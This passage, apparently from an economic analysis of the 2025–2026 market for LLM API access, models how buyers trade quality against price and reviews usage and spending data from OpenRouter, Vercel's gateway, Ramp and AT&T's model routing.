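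In a hypothetical market with two models, the strong one scores 60 on a quality index and costs $15 per million tokens, while the cheap one scores 45 and costs $0.30. Suppose a model's value to buyers is *a* times its quality minus *b* times its price, with *a* at 0.1 and *b* at 0.2. The values are then 3.00 and 4.44, and a logit model gives the strong model 19% of the market. Its share would rise to 64% if its developer cut the price to $5, and to 82% if it matched the cheap model's price. The typical buyer would pay *a*/*b*, or 50 cents more per million tokens, for each extra index point. A 15-point lead therefore justifies a premium of $7.50, about half the $14.70 premium the developer is charging.

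The three versions of the adoption claim correspond to different values of *a*, the weight buyers give to quality, and *b*, the weight they give to price. The strong version requires *a* to be so large that the best model takes nearly the whole market whatever it costs. The conditional version allows *b* to be large too, but requires quality to outweigh everything else when prices are equal. The weak version requires only that *a* be above zero.

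The formula unrealistically implies that if a model disappears, its customers move to the remaining models in proportion to those models' existing sales. By this logic, a programmer who lost the best coding model would be quite likely to switch to a popular translation model, when in practice she would look for another good coding model.

### The threshold model

In the threshold model, the buyer takes the cheapest model that is good enough for the task. Suppose three models are on sale and a company has 100 million tokens of work. A quality of 40 is enough for 70 million of those tokens, 50 is enough for another 20 million, and 60 is enough for the last 10 million.

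| Model | Quality | Price per million tokens | Token share | Spending | Spending share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40 | $0.30 | 70% | $21 | 10% |
| Medium | 50 | $2 | 20% | $40 | 19% |
| Large | 60 | $15 | 10% | $150 | 71% |

Matching each request to a suitable model is called *routing*. Suppose a company sends a tenth of its tokens to a large model and the rest to cheaper models, and pays $211 in total. It would pay $1,500 if it sent everything to the large model, so routing cuts its bill by 86%. The large model's developer would lose 90% of its revenue from this customer but still receive 71% of the customer's spending. A developer's sales can therefore fall sharply even when its share of spending is high.

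In this model, the effect of a quality improvement depends on which system improves. If the large model's quality rises to 70 at the same price, no existing work moves, and its developer gains only if the company has harder tasks that no model could do before. If the small model's quality rises to 50, it takes over all the medium model's work. The total bill falls to $177, and the large model's share of spending rises to 85% while its share of tokens stays the same. If the small model then reaches 60, the large model loses all its work.

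A price cut by the large model's developer may not increase sales. At $10 it sells the same 10 million tokens as at $15 and earns a third less. As long as no rival is good enough for the tasks the company uses the model for, the developer could even raise the price, up to what the work is worth to the company. A capability advantage is therefore very valuable, but only on tasks that need it.

Real buyers probably fall somewhere between the two models. Many tasks have no clear quality threshold. For example, a slightly better sales email might win slightly more customers. Buyers also don't know exactly what quality a task needs, or how well an AI system will handle a particular request, so a cautious buyer may pay for more quality than the task seems to need.

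### Small leads on long tasks

A small lead in reliability can determine whether a software agent is usable. If each step of a job succeeds with probability *p* and any failed step ruins the job, then a job of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*^*n*. Over 50 steps, a model that gets 99% of steps right completes 61% of jobs, while one that gets 95% right completes 8%. Over ten steps, they complete 90% and 60%, so the weaker model might be good enough for short jobs but not for long ones.

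The weaker model can still be cheaper if failures cost nothing beyond the tokens they use. Suppose each attempt uses a million tokens, and the company retries until the job succeeds. The strong model needs 1.65 attempts on average and the weak one needs 13. At $15 and $0.30 per million tokens, a finished job costs about $25 with the strong model and $4 with the weak one. But if checking each attempt takes $20 of a person's time, the totals are about $58 and $264. The strong model becomes the better buy once a check costs more than about $1.84.

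This calculation exaggerates the gap for agents that correct their own mistakes. If both models fixed half of their errors, they would complete 78% and 28% of 50-step jobs, a ratio of less than three instead of nearly eight. Retrying fails if the weak model makes the same mistake every time.

In Fortune's *Why every company wants an AI model router right now* (2026), Tomás Hernando Kofman, head of the routing company Not Diamond, says that choosing the wrong small model can be expensive because smaller models may take longer to do the same work. His company sells software for making that choice, but his claim is arithmetically sound for long jobs.

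### Quality and price by type of use

Buyers on OpenRouter chose models of very different quality for different work. Demirer and colleagues calculated the average Artificial Analysis score of the models handling each type of use between 7 November and 6 December 2025. Programming had the highest average, 0.51, followed by science at 0.47. Trivia averaged 0.37 and translation 0.32. The best available model scored above 0.7, so even programmers mostly used models well below the frontier.

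These averages are weaker evidence of quality thresholds than they seem, because use was highly concentrated within each category. Translation had a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (the sum of the squared percentage shares) of nearly 8,000, about what a single model with 89% of the tokens would produce. The translation average is therefore close to one model's score, and a few large customers could have chosen that model for its speed or its handling of a particular language.

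Prices also do not rise with the apparent stakes of the work. Users paid an average of $1.40 per million prompt tokens (units of the text they send to a model) for search engine optimisation, which aims to make web pages rank higher in search results. They paid $0.17 for translation and $0.16 for legal work. Legal users paid little even though mistakes in their work can be expensive and they were among the quickest to move to new versions of their preferred model. Perhaps much of the legal use was summarising long documents, which a cheap model does well.

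Buyers have also been moving to more capable models. The median token on OpenRouter went to a model scoring 0.30 in January 2025 and 0.44 by the end of the year, while the average price paid stayed at around $1 per million prompt tokens and between $2 and $4 per million output tokens. In a later version of the study, published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2026, Demirer and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of intelligence has fallen roughly a thousandfold. They explain, as quoted by the blogger asator in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, that firms respond to falling prices by buying better models instead of paying less for the same ones.

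A threshold model in which tasks never change doesn't easily explain that. If buyers had kept doing the same work at the same standard, falling prices would have cut the average price they paid. Buyers may value extra quality, as in the logit model, or cheaper capability may have brought in harder tasks that had not been worth automating. The totals don't show which explanation is right. The median would also rise if programming made up a growing share of use, even if no individual buyer changed models.

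When Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model that was not at the frontier, total use on OpenRouter grew along with use of the new model, and rival models lost little use. This gives some support to the idea that customers used it for work they had not been giving to any model.

More capable models cost more on average, but the correlation is weak. Across 152 models, Demirer and colleagues found that one more index point (0.01 on the scale above) went with a 3.9% higher price for prompt tokens, so a model ten points better would cost about 48% more. But the score alone explained only a tenth of the variation in log prices, and models with nearly the same score differed in price by a factor of up to 100. After adjusting for other features, open-weight models cost about 87% less than closed ones with the same score, a much larger price difference than the one associated with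 ten points of measured capability.

The 3.9% figure also describes list prices, which depend on sellers' costs and competitors as well as on demand. It doesn't measure what buyers would pay for a better model, which depends on *a*/*b* in the logit model. It probably understates the premium too, because sellers also charged relatively more for the more capable models' replies, and the median model's reply tokens cost three times as much as its prompt tokens.

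### Elasticity across hosts of the same model

Economists measure how strongly buyers react to price by estimating the price elasticity, the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price rises by 1%. At an elasticity of −2, a 1% price increase reduces the quantity bought by 2%. If the elasticity is more negative than −1, a price cut increases revenue.

It is difficult to estimate how buyers trade quality against price because better models tend to be both more expensive and more popular. A simple comparison across models could suggest that high prices have no effect on sales, or even increase them, when the buyers were paying for quality. Economists call this an identification problem because one can't tell from the data alone which factor caused the sales.

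Demirer and colleagues partly separated the effect of price from that of quality by studying open-weight models that several companies host. DeepSeek's model, for example, is the same whichever company runs it, so quality stays fixed while the price varies. Using 32,539 daily observations of hosts' prices and tokens, they estimated an elasticity of −0.55 when adjusting only for the date. Adding an adjustment for each model moved the estimate to −1.08, as one would expect if quality had been hiding the effect of price. Their preferred estimate, −1.11, also adjusts for lasting differences between hosts and for daily changes in each model's popularity.

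At a price elasticity of −1.11, a host that cuts its price by 10% sells about 12% more tokens and earns almost the same revenue. The elasticity could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.7 to −1.5, so revenue may rise or fall.

This is a surprisingly weak reaction to price for what is technically the same product, though hosts differ in speed, reliability and data policies, and some customers may never compare them. Part of the reaction may not come from customers, because OpenRouter's software chooses the host for anyone who doesn't specify one, partly on price. Because the estimate holds the model fixed, it doesn't show how buyers react to quality, and it covers no closed models.

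Demirer and colleagues use the result to assess whether AI shows the *Jevons paradox*, in which making a resource cheaper to use leads people to consume more of it in total. Here, that would mean cheaper AI raises total spending on computation. Customers who switch hosts add nothing to the total, so demand across the whole market must be less elastic than demand for a single host. The researchers conclude that price cuts don't raise total spending in the short run. They leave open whether cuts do so over several years, since firms need time to build products around cheaper models, and total use has grown enormously as prices have fallen.

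### Substitution between open and closed models

In *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, a student thesis at New York University, Lisk (2026) used weekly OpenRouter data from August 2025 to February 2026 to estimate how buyers move between models. Individual models' prices hardly ever changed in that period, so he grouped each developer's models into flagship, balanced and value products and tracked each group's average price.

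His nested-logit model corrects the unrealistic feature of the plain logit by putting products into "nests" whose members can be closer substitutes for each other. One nest held open models and the other held closed ones. Leaving out the adjustments for quality, week and other features, the equation is

ln(*s*) − ln(*s*₀) = α ln(*p*) + σ ln(*g*),

where *s* is a product's market share, *p* its price and *g* its share within its own nest. The term *s*₀ is the share of the "outside option", which here means using a model somewhere other than OpenRouter. The number σ measures how much closer the products in a nest are to each other than to the rest. At zero the equation reduces to a plain logit, and near one almost all switching happens inside the nest.

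Lisk estimated α at −0.21 and σ at 0.78. For a product with a very small share, the elasticity is α/(1 − σ), or about −0.96. Larger products lose proportionally less demand when their prices rise, because rivals have a smaller share of the customers in their nest. The average elasticity was −0.78.

His clearer finding is that customers switch more readily between products in the same nest. When one product's price rose by 10%, sales of another product in its nest rose by about 1.3%, about 15 times as much as sales of a product in the other nest. If this is right, cheap open models in that period competed mostly with each other, which would help explain how closed developers could charge so much more for the same score.

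The elasticity of −0.78 is much less certain. It implies that developers could have earned more by raising prices. Lisk suggests that they were holding prices down to attract users and build switching costs. But the figure also depends on his guess that half of the market lies outside OpenRouter. Assuming a third gives −1.10, and assuming two thirds gives the implausible result that higher prices increase sales. The ratio between the nests barely changed when he assumed a third, but became unstable when he assumed 60% or more.

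To separate the effect of price on sales from the effect of sales on his average prices, Lisk used the number and quality of competing products, and the quality of a developer's other products, as indirect predictors of price. The method assumes that these predictors affect sales only through a product's price and its position in its nest. That is doubtful for the quality of a developer's other products, since an excellent flagship could make customers more willing to try the developer's cheaper models. Because open models are usually cheap, a division between open and closed models may also partly be a division by price.

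### The GPT-5.6 price cuts

OpenAI's price cuts in the summer of 2026 were a more direct test, because the prices of particular models changed sharply within days. GPT-5.6 came in three versions: Luna, the cheapest and fastest; Terra, in the middle; and Sol, the most powerful. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* announced that from 30 July Luna would cost $0.20 per million input tokens and Terra $2, with Sol's price unchanged. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) put the cuts at about 80% for Luna and 20% for Terra, and linked the pressure on OpenAI to cheaper Chinese open-weight models.

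OpenRouter's customers got a further 50% off Luna and Terra from 27 July to 14 August. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* compares average daily use in that period with the previous 19 days. The table's last column multiplies the change in tokens by the change in price, using the full discounts that applied from 30 July, so it is a rough estimate of the change in spending.

| Model | Price compared with launch | Tokens compared with before | Implied spending |
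|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 10% | 13.8 times | 1.4 times |
| Terra | 40% | 5.6 times | 2.2 times |
| Sol | 100% | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |

These changes correspond to elasticities of about −1.1 for Luna and −1.9 for Terra, stronger than Lisk's average. All three models launched on 9 July, so use of Luna and Terra might have grown anyway as developers tried them. Sol's use rose only slightly over the same weeks, which suggests that ordinary growth explains little of the jump, though Sol's customers may differ from Luna's.

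Spending on the discounted models rose, but mostly by displacing other models. Luna and Terra together went from 0.7% to 7.8% of all OpenRouter tokens. About three quarters of that gain came from other developers' share and the rest from OpenAI's other models. This is strong evidence that price moves customers between models, but weak evidence for the Jevons paradox in OpenRouter's title, because the paradox concerns total consumption.

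Many customers left when the discount ended. Of the more than 100,000 who had used Luna or Terra, 32% used either model in the following six days, and 18% used them at least as heavily as before. Yet total daily tokens for the two models were 1.38 times higher than during the discount. OpenRouter said in a post on X that this was "mostly thanks to a few whales", meaning very large customers. OpenAI's own price cuts also stayed in place, so Luna still cost about 80% less than at launch. The large customers may have needed a few weeks to test the models before moving serious work to them. If so, a short study understates how much customers respond to a lasting price cut.

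Cutting the price of Luna and Terra but not Sol makes sense under the threshold model if the developer's cheaper products face good-enough rivals. But on 17 August Sol got its own 50% discount on OpenRouter, and its use jumped immediately. In the simplest threshold model, the discount would not have drawn work from models that were already good enough and still cost less than Sol. Either some customers had been choosing between Sol and similarly strong models from other developers, or they had wanted Sol's extra quality but found it too expensive.

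### Routing at AT&T

According to Kofman in Fortune, most companies still use the most powerful model for everything. This can be consistent with the OpenRouter figures, because OpenRouter's customers have already chosen a service that makes comparing models easy. Other companies may default to the strongest model because nobody there has compared the alternatives, rather than because they value capability above all else.

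Markus (2026), chief data officer of the American telecoms company AT&T, writes in *The Tokenomics Equation* that people often default to the newest models, although only a small percentage of the company's tasks need them. AT&T describes moving away from this habit with a router that weighs speed, cost and expected quality at each turn of a conversation to pick a model. Its designers score routing decisions on thousands of benchmark tasks, and the router can pass a request up from an open model to a premium one, as Mark Austin, an AT&T vice president, explained in Fierce Network's *Open models are driving AT&T’s AI ‘tokenomics’ strategy*.

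Switching models in the middle of a job can cost more than it saves. Providers cache the text that a model has already processed, and AT&T pays about a tenth of the normal price to reuse it. If an agent has built up 200,000 tokens of context on a model that costs $2 per million, reusing that context costs $0.04 per turn. Switching to a model that costs $0.50 per million would cost $0.10 on the first turn, because the new model has no cached context, and $0.01 on each turn after that. The switch breaks even only after two further turns, so a router that ignores the cache would switch too often near the end of a job.

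Trying the cheap model first makes sense when mistakes are easy to spot. Suppose the cheap model costs *c* per attempt, the strong one costs *C* and always succeeds, and checking either model's answer costs *k*. Starting with the cheap model then saves money when its chance of success is above (*c* + *k*)/(*C* + *k*). If the cheap model costs $0.30, the strong one costs $15 and checks are free, that threshold is 2%. If each check costs $20, it rises to 58%.

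AT&T's best-known reported result is that routing cut the cost of coding and some other advanced tasks by as much as 56% while quality fell by only 2%. PYMNTS's *AT&T Slashes AI Costs by Adopting Model Routers and Open Source* relays this from a report in The Information, based on an interview with Austin. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reported it as a 56% cut in AT&T's whole AI bill, although the passage it quotes covers only those tasks. Markus gives savings of "as much as 90%". Both figures are maximums from AT&T, which is proud of its router, and nobody outside the company has checked them.

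How much a 2% loss matters depends on what AT&T measured. If two more tasks in every hundred fail, most companies would accept that for half the cost. But if each step becomes less reliable, an agent that falls from 99% to 97% per step would complete 22% of 50-step jobs instead of 61%. AT&T's developers apparently make a similar distinction, since they still use cutting-edge models to write complex code and cheaper ones for lighter work, such as summarising code that colleagues have submitted.

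AT&T's treatment of older systems closely follows the threshold model. Austin estimates that open models are six to ten months behind the best closed ones, so an open model should now be able to handle any task that a closed model handled well more than a year ago, perhaps after some changes to the prompt. About a quarter of AT&T's tokens go to such tasks, and the company is moving them to open models. For seven uses it has dropped generative AI altogether. These mostly involved sorting items into a few fixed categories, which a small conventional machine-learning model can do. Such models are examples of the narrow services that Drexler expected to win on cost.

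Some buyers consider factors other than price and general capability. AT&T has concentrated on American open models and is still assessing the risks of using DeepSeek's and Moonshot's. It also trained its own version of Google's open model Gemma on telecoms material, because most large general models lacked enough knowledge of the industry. T-Mobile told Fierce Network, in *T-Mobile says open AI models aren’t just about cost*, that closed models are still ahead for real-time voice conversations with customers.

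Mills (2026), in *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs*, argues that routing turns models into commodities and could threaten the leading developers' profit margins. Matan Grinberg, whose company Factory sells routing, told her that several developers can still win because routers also bring their models to more users and more work. AT&T's figures fit both views. Its use grew from about 8 billion tokens a day to more than 45 billion in a year, while costs stayed roughly flat. Austin expects open models to handle 25% to 40% of the tokens this year, which would leave at least 27 billion a day for closed models, over three times AT&T's total use a year earlier. But AT&T also aims to keep its employees' spending on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models flat, so those developers may do far more work for about the same money.

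## Which models the paid market used in 2025 and 2026

AT&T is a single buyer with its own router. Among the many thousands of buyers on OpenRouter and Vercel's gateway, most use shifted from closed to open-weight models in about a year. In 2025 OpenRouter's customers sent most of their work to closed models, which cost several times as much as open-weight models that scored almost as well. By the autumn of 2026 open-weight models processed most of the tokens on both platforms, although closed models still accounted for most of the spending on Vercel's.

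### Closed models in 2025

Nagle and Yue collected daily prices and token counts for the models on OpenRouter from May to September 2025. Open-weight models processed 15% to 30% of the tokens each week, about 21% on average, and brought in about 4% of the revenue. In the week of 14 September, Anthropic's models earned about $2.7 million on the platform and Google's earned $831,000. DeepSeek's models earned $76,000, the most among open-weight models.

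That summer, buyers paid an average of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open-weight ones. Closed models were therefore about eight times as expensive, though the ratio was closer to six in the study's week-by-week comparison. Competition among hosts explains much of the price difference. Sixteen companies sold access to DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft sold GPT-5.

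The closed models' lead in performance was much smaller. Open-weight models scored about 90% as high as closed models on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. They scored 83% as high on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, and 97% as high on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers.

Nagle and Yue also used a regression to estimate that open-weight models got 63% to 88% fewer tokens than closed models with the same price and benchmark scores. Openness may not have caused the gap, since closed developers have better-known brands. The estimate is no longer statistically significant when the regression lets the effect of benchmark scores differ between open-weight and closed models.

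### The $24.8 billion estimate

Nagle and Yue call a closed model "observably dominated" when an open-weight model beats it on a benchmark and costs less, as Qwen 235B did with GPT-4.1. They looked for such an alternative to each closed model in use in each week from June to August 2025. When they found one, they calculated how much money moving all the closed model's tokens to it would have saved. For example, moving 10 million tokens from a model priced at $2 per million to one priced at $0.18 per million saves $18.20. They did this for four benchmarks and tried three ways of choosing a replacement when several models qualified: the strongest, the cheapest or the best value for money.

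These switches would have cut spending on OpenRouter by 57% to 80%, with a median of 70.6%, and raised the average benchmark score by about 14%. Nagle and Yue estimated the whole 2025 market at $35.1 billion by extrapolating from a Menlo Ventures survey, and a 70.6% saving on that is $24.8 billion. With other estimates of the market's size, the saving could reach $48.3 billion.

The size of the market is a weak point in this calculation. Demirer and colleagues cite the same survey to show that companies' spending on model access had reached $8.4 billion by the middle of 2025, up from $3.5 billion in January. If those are annual rates and growth continued at that pace, total spending in 2025 was about $9.5 billion and the possible saving was under $7 billion, though the 70.6% would not change.

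A more basic objection is that benchmarks miss much of what buyers value. Each run of the simulation uses a single benchmark, so a closed model can lose all its customers because of its score on science questions. LiveCodeBench is also a poor guide to programming, the largest use on OpenRouter, because its contest problems are short and self-contained, while a working programmer may need to find a bug in a large existing program. Much of the dominated use was of Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4, which could have been better at that work despite lower scores on both tests. Nagle and Yue list this as a possible explanation, and mention that standard tests may also miss safety, style and invented facts. Eastwood, in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?*, adds that the estimate leaves out the cost of switching, which Nagle considers a valid reason to stay with a closed model.

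Some of the apparent waste also had little to do with whether models were open. Nagle and Yue ran the exercise in reverse, moving users of open-weight models to the cheapest closed model that performed at least as well. This would have raised spending by only 1.0% to 3.5% of the platform's revenue, because closed developers sold small, cheap models such as Google's Gemini Flash Lite. Many customers of older closed models could therefore have saved money by switching to a newer closed one.

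### Turnover among the leaders

Buyers on OpenRouter changed models quickly in 2025, according to Demirer and colleagues. The ten most-used models in December accounted for about 60% of the platform's tokens that month, up from about 30% in September. In February, none of the ten had been released.

The leading developer changed almost as often. Anthropic reached 50% of tokens early in the year with Claude 3.5 and 3.7. Google then overtook it with Gemini 2.0 and 2.5, reaching just over 40% by the middle of the year. In late August, xAI took customers from both with its programming model, Grok Code Fast 1. A capability advantage could win a large share of use in weeks, but rivals could take that share away within months.

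Anthropic's new Sonnet models mostly replaced its earlier Sonnets in token use, while use of other developers' models stayed about the same. This suggests that Anthropic's customers saw something in its models that rivals didn't offer, but reluctance to switch developers would produce the same pattern.

Demirer and colleagues write in their introduction that the open-weight share in 2025 was "consistently below 30%", but in their section on market shares they report that it rose from about 25% in January to 45% in August and fell back to 25% by December. Nagle and Yue found a share of at most 30% in an overlapping period on the same platform. The figures may count different tokens, since Demirer and colleagues exclude free requests from some of their analyses, but that is a guess. By all of these figures, closed models kept the majority throughout 2025.

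### The reversal on Vercel's gateway

Vercel's reports show open-weight models overtaking closed ones on its gateway in August 2026. Vercel's own pages are the best source for the early months. Its *AI Gateway Production Index — July 2026* (2026) covers April to June, and its August report covers July. Kitson (2026) summarises the next report, which covers August, in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* on the Irish technology site TechCentral. Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week* gives figures for September, and the French news site Clubic gives some for October in *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines, selon Vercel*.

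| Month | Open-weight tokens | Open-weight spending | Anthropic's spending share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 7% | – | at least 61% | Banyan Hill, Kitson |
| April 2026 | 11% | under 4% | at least 61% | Vercel, Kitson |
| June | 29% | under 4% | 61% | Vercel |
| July | 36% | 8.6% | 65% | Vercel |
| August | 56% | 14% | 64% | Kitson |
| September | 71% | about 23% | – | Banyan Hill |
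| October | – | – | about 32% | Clubic |

Reports differ on the early figures. TechRadar's *AI models are becoming outdated at record speed* (2026) puts the December share at 10% instead of 7%, and Kitson gives 13% for April instead of 11%. Vercel warns that it may revise past months' figures when its methods change, which could explain both differences. Both are small compared with the rise of more than 60 points.

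Most of the early growth came from DeepSeek. Vercel (2026) reported that DeepSeek's share of the gateway's tokens rose from less than 1% in April to 17% in May, after it released V4 Flash and V4 Pro. Its share of spending was only about 1%. V4 Flash cost $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens. By July, DeepSeek had a quarter of all tokens.

Through July, Google lost far more token share than Anthropic. Google's share fell from nearly 40% in April to 11% in July, and most of what it lost in personal-assistant applications that month went to DeepSeek. Anthropic's share fell by only two points in July, to 30%. Cheap open-weight models were therefore displacing cheap closed ones, while expensive closed models kept most of their share. Anthropic's share must also have fallen by September, when all closed developers together had less than 30% of the tokens.

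This looks like a partial correction of the pattern Nagle and Yue found. The dominated models in their study included the Claude Sonnets and fast, cheap models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google's customers moved to cheaper open-weight models the following year, which suggests that they had stayed mainly for the price. Anthropic's customers kept paying, so its models probably had qualities that the benchmarks missed.

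Developers of open-weight models began to earn significant revenue only when they offered more capable and more expensive models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2 cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models. The two companies accounted for over 90% of the growth in open-weight spending in July. Vercel found that most of K3's use was new, since use of Moonshot's older models fell only slightly. That comparison covers only Moonshot's customers, so K3 may still have taken usage from other companies' models.

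### Chinese models on OpenRouter

OpenRouter changed in the same direction, and earlier. Open-weight models accounted for about a third of its tokens by late 2025, according to a Mozilla report summarised in Help Net Security's *Nearly half of open-source AI projects never reach production* (2026). In *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, the venture investor Tunguz (2026) calculated that they had 69.1% of the tokens that OpenRouter lists by model by the beginning of June 2026.

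Most of these models are Chinese. Tunguz reports that the lead among open-weight models passed from DeepSeek to MiniMax and Moonshot's Kimi around the end of 2025, and that later releases from Xiaomi, Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek changed the order again. In late November 2026, the Chinese models in OpenRouter's top nine alone accounted for about 66% of the platform's tokens.

Token counts exaggerated the change at first. According to Mozilla, the five models with the most tokens in June were all open-weight, but Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* points out that closed models still handled more requests. One of the five, Owl Alpha, was an anonymous test model, so it may not have been open-weight. By early October the Chinese developers were ahead in requests too.

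OpenRouter is also small compared with the developers' own services. It processed a little over a trillion tokens a day in late 2025, while OpenAI alone sold about 8.6 trillion a day through its API that October, according to Andreessen Horowitz's website. If OpenAI's direct customers never considered a Chinese model, the reversal on OpenRouter could leave most of the market unchanged.

Ramp, which sells payment cards and expense software to American businesses, has data on a broader group of buyers. Fortune (2026) reported in September that only 3.6% of the businesses on its platform used open-source or Chinese models. This figure counts companies, not tokens, and it may miss some users, because a company that runs DeepSeek's model through Amazon's cloud may appear in payment records as an Amazon customer. Even so, it suggests that a fairly small group of heavy users produced the large volumes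 on the two platforms.

Mozilla's survey found that 73% of large companies had adopted closed AI and 57% used open models. Only just over half of the organisations using open models had put them into production, so a count of open-model users would include many that had never got past a trial.

### The price war

Closed developers rarely changed their prices in 2025. Demirer and colleagues found that prices changed in 0.9% of weekly observations for closed models and 10.5% for open-weight models, weighted by use. Anthropic launched Claude 4 Sonnet at the same price as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so customers got a better model but could not get the old one for less.

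Developers cut prices much more aggressively in 2026. OpenAI's cuts to GPT-5.6 that summer are the clearest case among the closed models. Fortune reported that the average price Ramp's customers paid OpenAI fell 38% between the beginning of August and early September. It also described a brutal price war among Chinese developers. Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) reports that the average price per million tokens fell 21% in one month in the autumn.

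The average price can fall because providers cut prices or because customers move to cheaper models, and the platforms' totals combine both effects. Vercel separated them for July, when its average price fell 13.6%. The average would have stayed about level if customers had used the same mix of models as in June, so the fall came entirely from customers choosing cheaper models. OpenAI's average price per token fell by more than 40% that month because 85% of its additional tokens went to GPT-5 Nano, the cheapest GPT-5 model.

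Cost per token fell much less for the typical customer than for the gateway as a whole. Among teams that used more than 10 million tokens in both months, the median fell 2.9% in July and 7.6% in August, against 13.6% and 23.2% for the gateway. The largest users of cheap models account for much of the difference. Vercel also notes that teams paying well above the average in June tended to cut their costs in July, while teams paying below it tended to pay more. Some of that would happen by chance, because an unusually expensive month is usually followed by a more ordinary one.

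Estimates of the long-run decline in prices also depend on the method. Mozilla calculates that the price of the cheapest model with roughly GPT-4's performance fell fiftyfold over the past 36 months, from $20 to about $0.40 per million tokens. Demirer and colleagues estimated a thousandfold fall, but they tracked the lowest input price at a given score on the Artificial Analysis index, while Mozilla combined input and output prices. Both declines are far larger than any change in the premium for the best models.

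### OpenAI and Anthropic

Anthropic passed OpenAI in business spending in mid-2025, according to Menlo Ventures, which surveyed over 150 technical leaders and has invested in Anthropic. At the time, companies were concentrating their spending on a few strong closed models, and Menlo attributed the slowdown in open-source adoption to a lack of breakthroughs from Western open developers. Chinese developers have since made such breakthroughs, which help companies that are willing to use Chinese models.

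Anthropic received at least 61% of spending on Vercel's gateway in every month from December 2025 to August 2026. Its average price per token in July was 4.4 times that of all other developers combined, up from 3.4 times in June. In coding, the largest use on the gateway, Anthropic received more than 80% of spending, while DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the tokens. Open-weight models gained share in July, but Anthropic's sales on the gateway still rose by about 46% because total spending was growing fast.

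By October its share had fallen to about 32%, half its December level, while OpenAI's had risen from about 9% to nearly 15%. A change in Vercel's method is unlikely to explain much of this, because the implied December share of about 64% fits the earlier reports. Most of the fall must therefore have happened in September and October. Open-weight models gained about 19 points between June and September, far more than OpenAI did over the whole period.

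Anthropic still earned more than any other company. Its Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, took just over 14% of all spending on the gateway in October, according to TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models* (2026). That was nearly as much as all of OpenAI's models combined.

Spending growth slowed at both companies in October, according to Ramp. Its customers spent 2.1% more on OpenAI's tokens than in September and 0.5% more on Anthropic's. Prices were down by about a fifth, so the number of tokens they bought must have grown by about 28%, with the lower prices roughly offsetting the extra use.

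Ramp found that, among its customers, 1% of businesses provide 80% of the two companies' revenue. These businesses are mostly venture-funded technology, finance and technical-services firms. In October, the top 1% spent a median of $10,200 per employee on AI, while the median business spent $16.32. A few hundred engineering managers could therefore decide which developer leads, and their preferences are weak evidence of what a hospital or a builder would buy.

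Engineering teams made up 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department, but their spending had fallen from its summer peak. Customer support's share grew from 0.8% in June to 13.3%. Ramp expects support teams to favour faster, cheaper models over the strongest ones, since answering a question about a delivery rarely requires frontier capability.

### The uptake of GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra shows that buyers will still pay more for a large gain in capability. It reached Vercel's gateway on 3 September 2026 at twice the price per token of GPT-5.6 Sol. Two days later it accounted for a third of spending on OpenAI's models there, and its share ranged from 28% to 39% over the following weeks, Kitson reports.

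Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 two days before Astra, at the same price. Over their first 12 days, Astra received 7.7% of the gateway's spending and Fable 5.1 received 3.7%, and twice as many teams used Astra. Price can't explain the difference, so buyers probably preferred Astra for its performance, though the publicity around its launch may also have helped.

Astra's share of tokens was much smaller than its share of revenue. Between 4 and 16 September, Astra and Sol together accounted for 27% of OpenAI's tokens and 71% of its revenue on the gateway. If Astra earned about a third of the revenue at twice Sol's price, it processed only about 8% of the tokens. OpenAI's cheap Luna and Nano models processed more than twice as many tokens as Astra and Sol combined, for about a ninth of the money.

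Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most capable model, fell from 13.2% of the gateway's spending in July to 4.9% in August after Anthropic offered Opus 5 at about half the price. Nine in ten teams using Fable 5 cut back, and more of them moved to Opus 5 than to any other model. These teams apparently needed a very strong model, but few were willing to pay twice as much for the most capable one.

### How far open models trail

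Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has estimated that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. Nagle and Yue counted the weeks from the release of a leading closed model until an open-weight model matched its score. On GPQA, this took an average of 27 weeks in the first half of 2024, 17 in the second half, and 13 in the first half of 2025.

In Mozilla's comparison of the best open and closed models, the closed models' lead in scores fell from 8 points in January 2024 to nearly zero in February 2025, after DeepSeek released R1. The lead was back up to 3.3 points in 2026 because closed developers pulled ahead again with reasoning models. Mozilla also reports that open models are equal or nearly equal to closed ones in coding and general knowledge, but still behind in reasoning, finding information in long documents, and agent work.

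The gap is larger on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives more weight to agent work. The best open-weight model averaged 71% of the top score over the latest 13 weeks that Tunguz (2026) examined in August. The gap was smallest in late May, when DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 45 and the top score was 56. A four-month lag is consistent with an 11-point gap if the top score rises by nearly three points a month.

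How much open-weight models' four-month delay matters depends on the buyer. A typical model on Vercel's gateway peaks within four weeks of its launch, and its use then halves about every six weeks, assuming the half-life in Vercel's November report is measured from the peak. After four months it has lost roughly four fifths of its peak use. By the time an open-weight model matches a closed one, most of the closed model's customers have moved on, often to a stronger closed model. A company that only wants to sort its support emails can wait four months and then permanently stop paying the premium for a closed model.

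Open-weight models are not always much cheaper than closed ones. In July 2026, the median frontier open-weight model cost only about 15% less than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, while the cheapest, DeepSeek V4 Flash, cost about 90% less (Tunguz, 2026). Developers that spend heavily to reach the frontier may want to recover some of that cost, and larger models take more computing power to run.

### Two readings of the evidence

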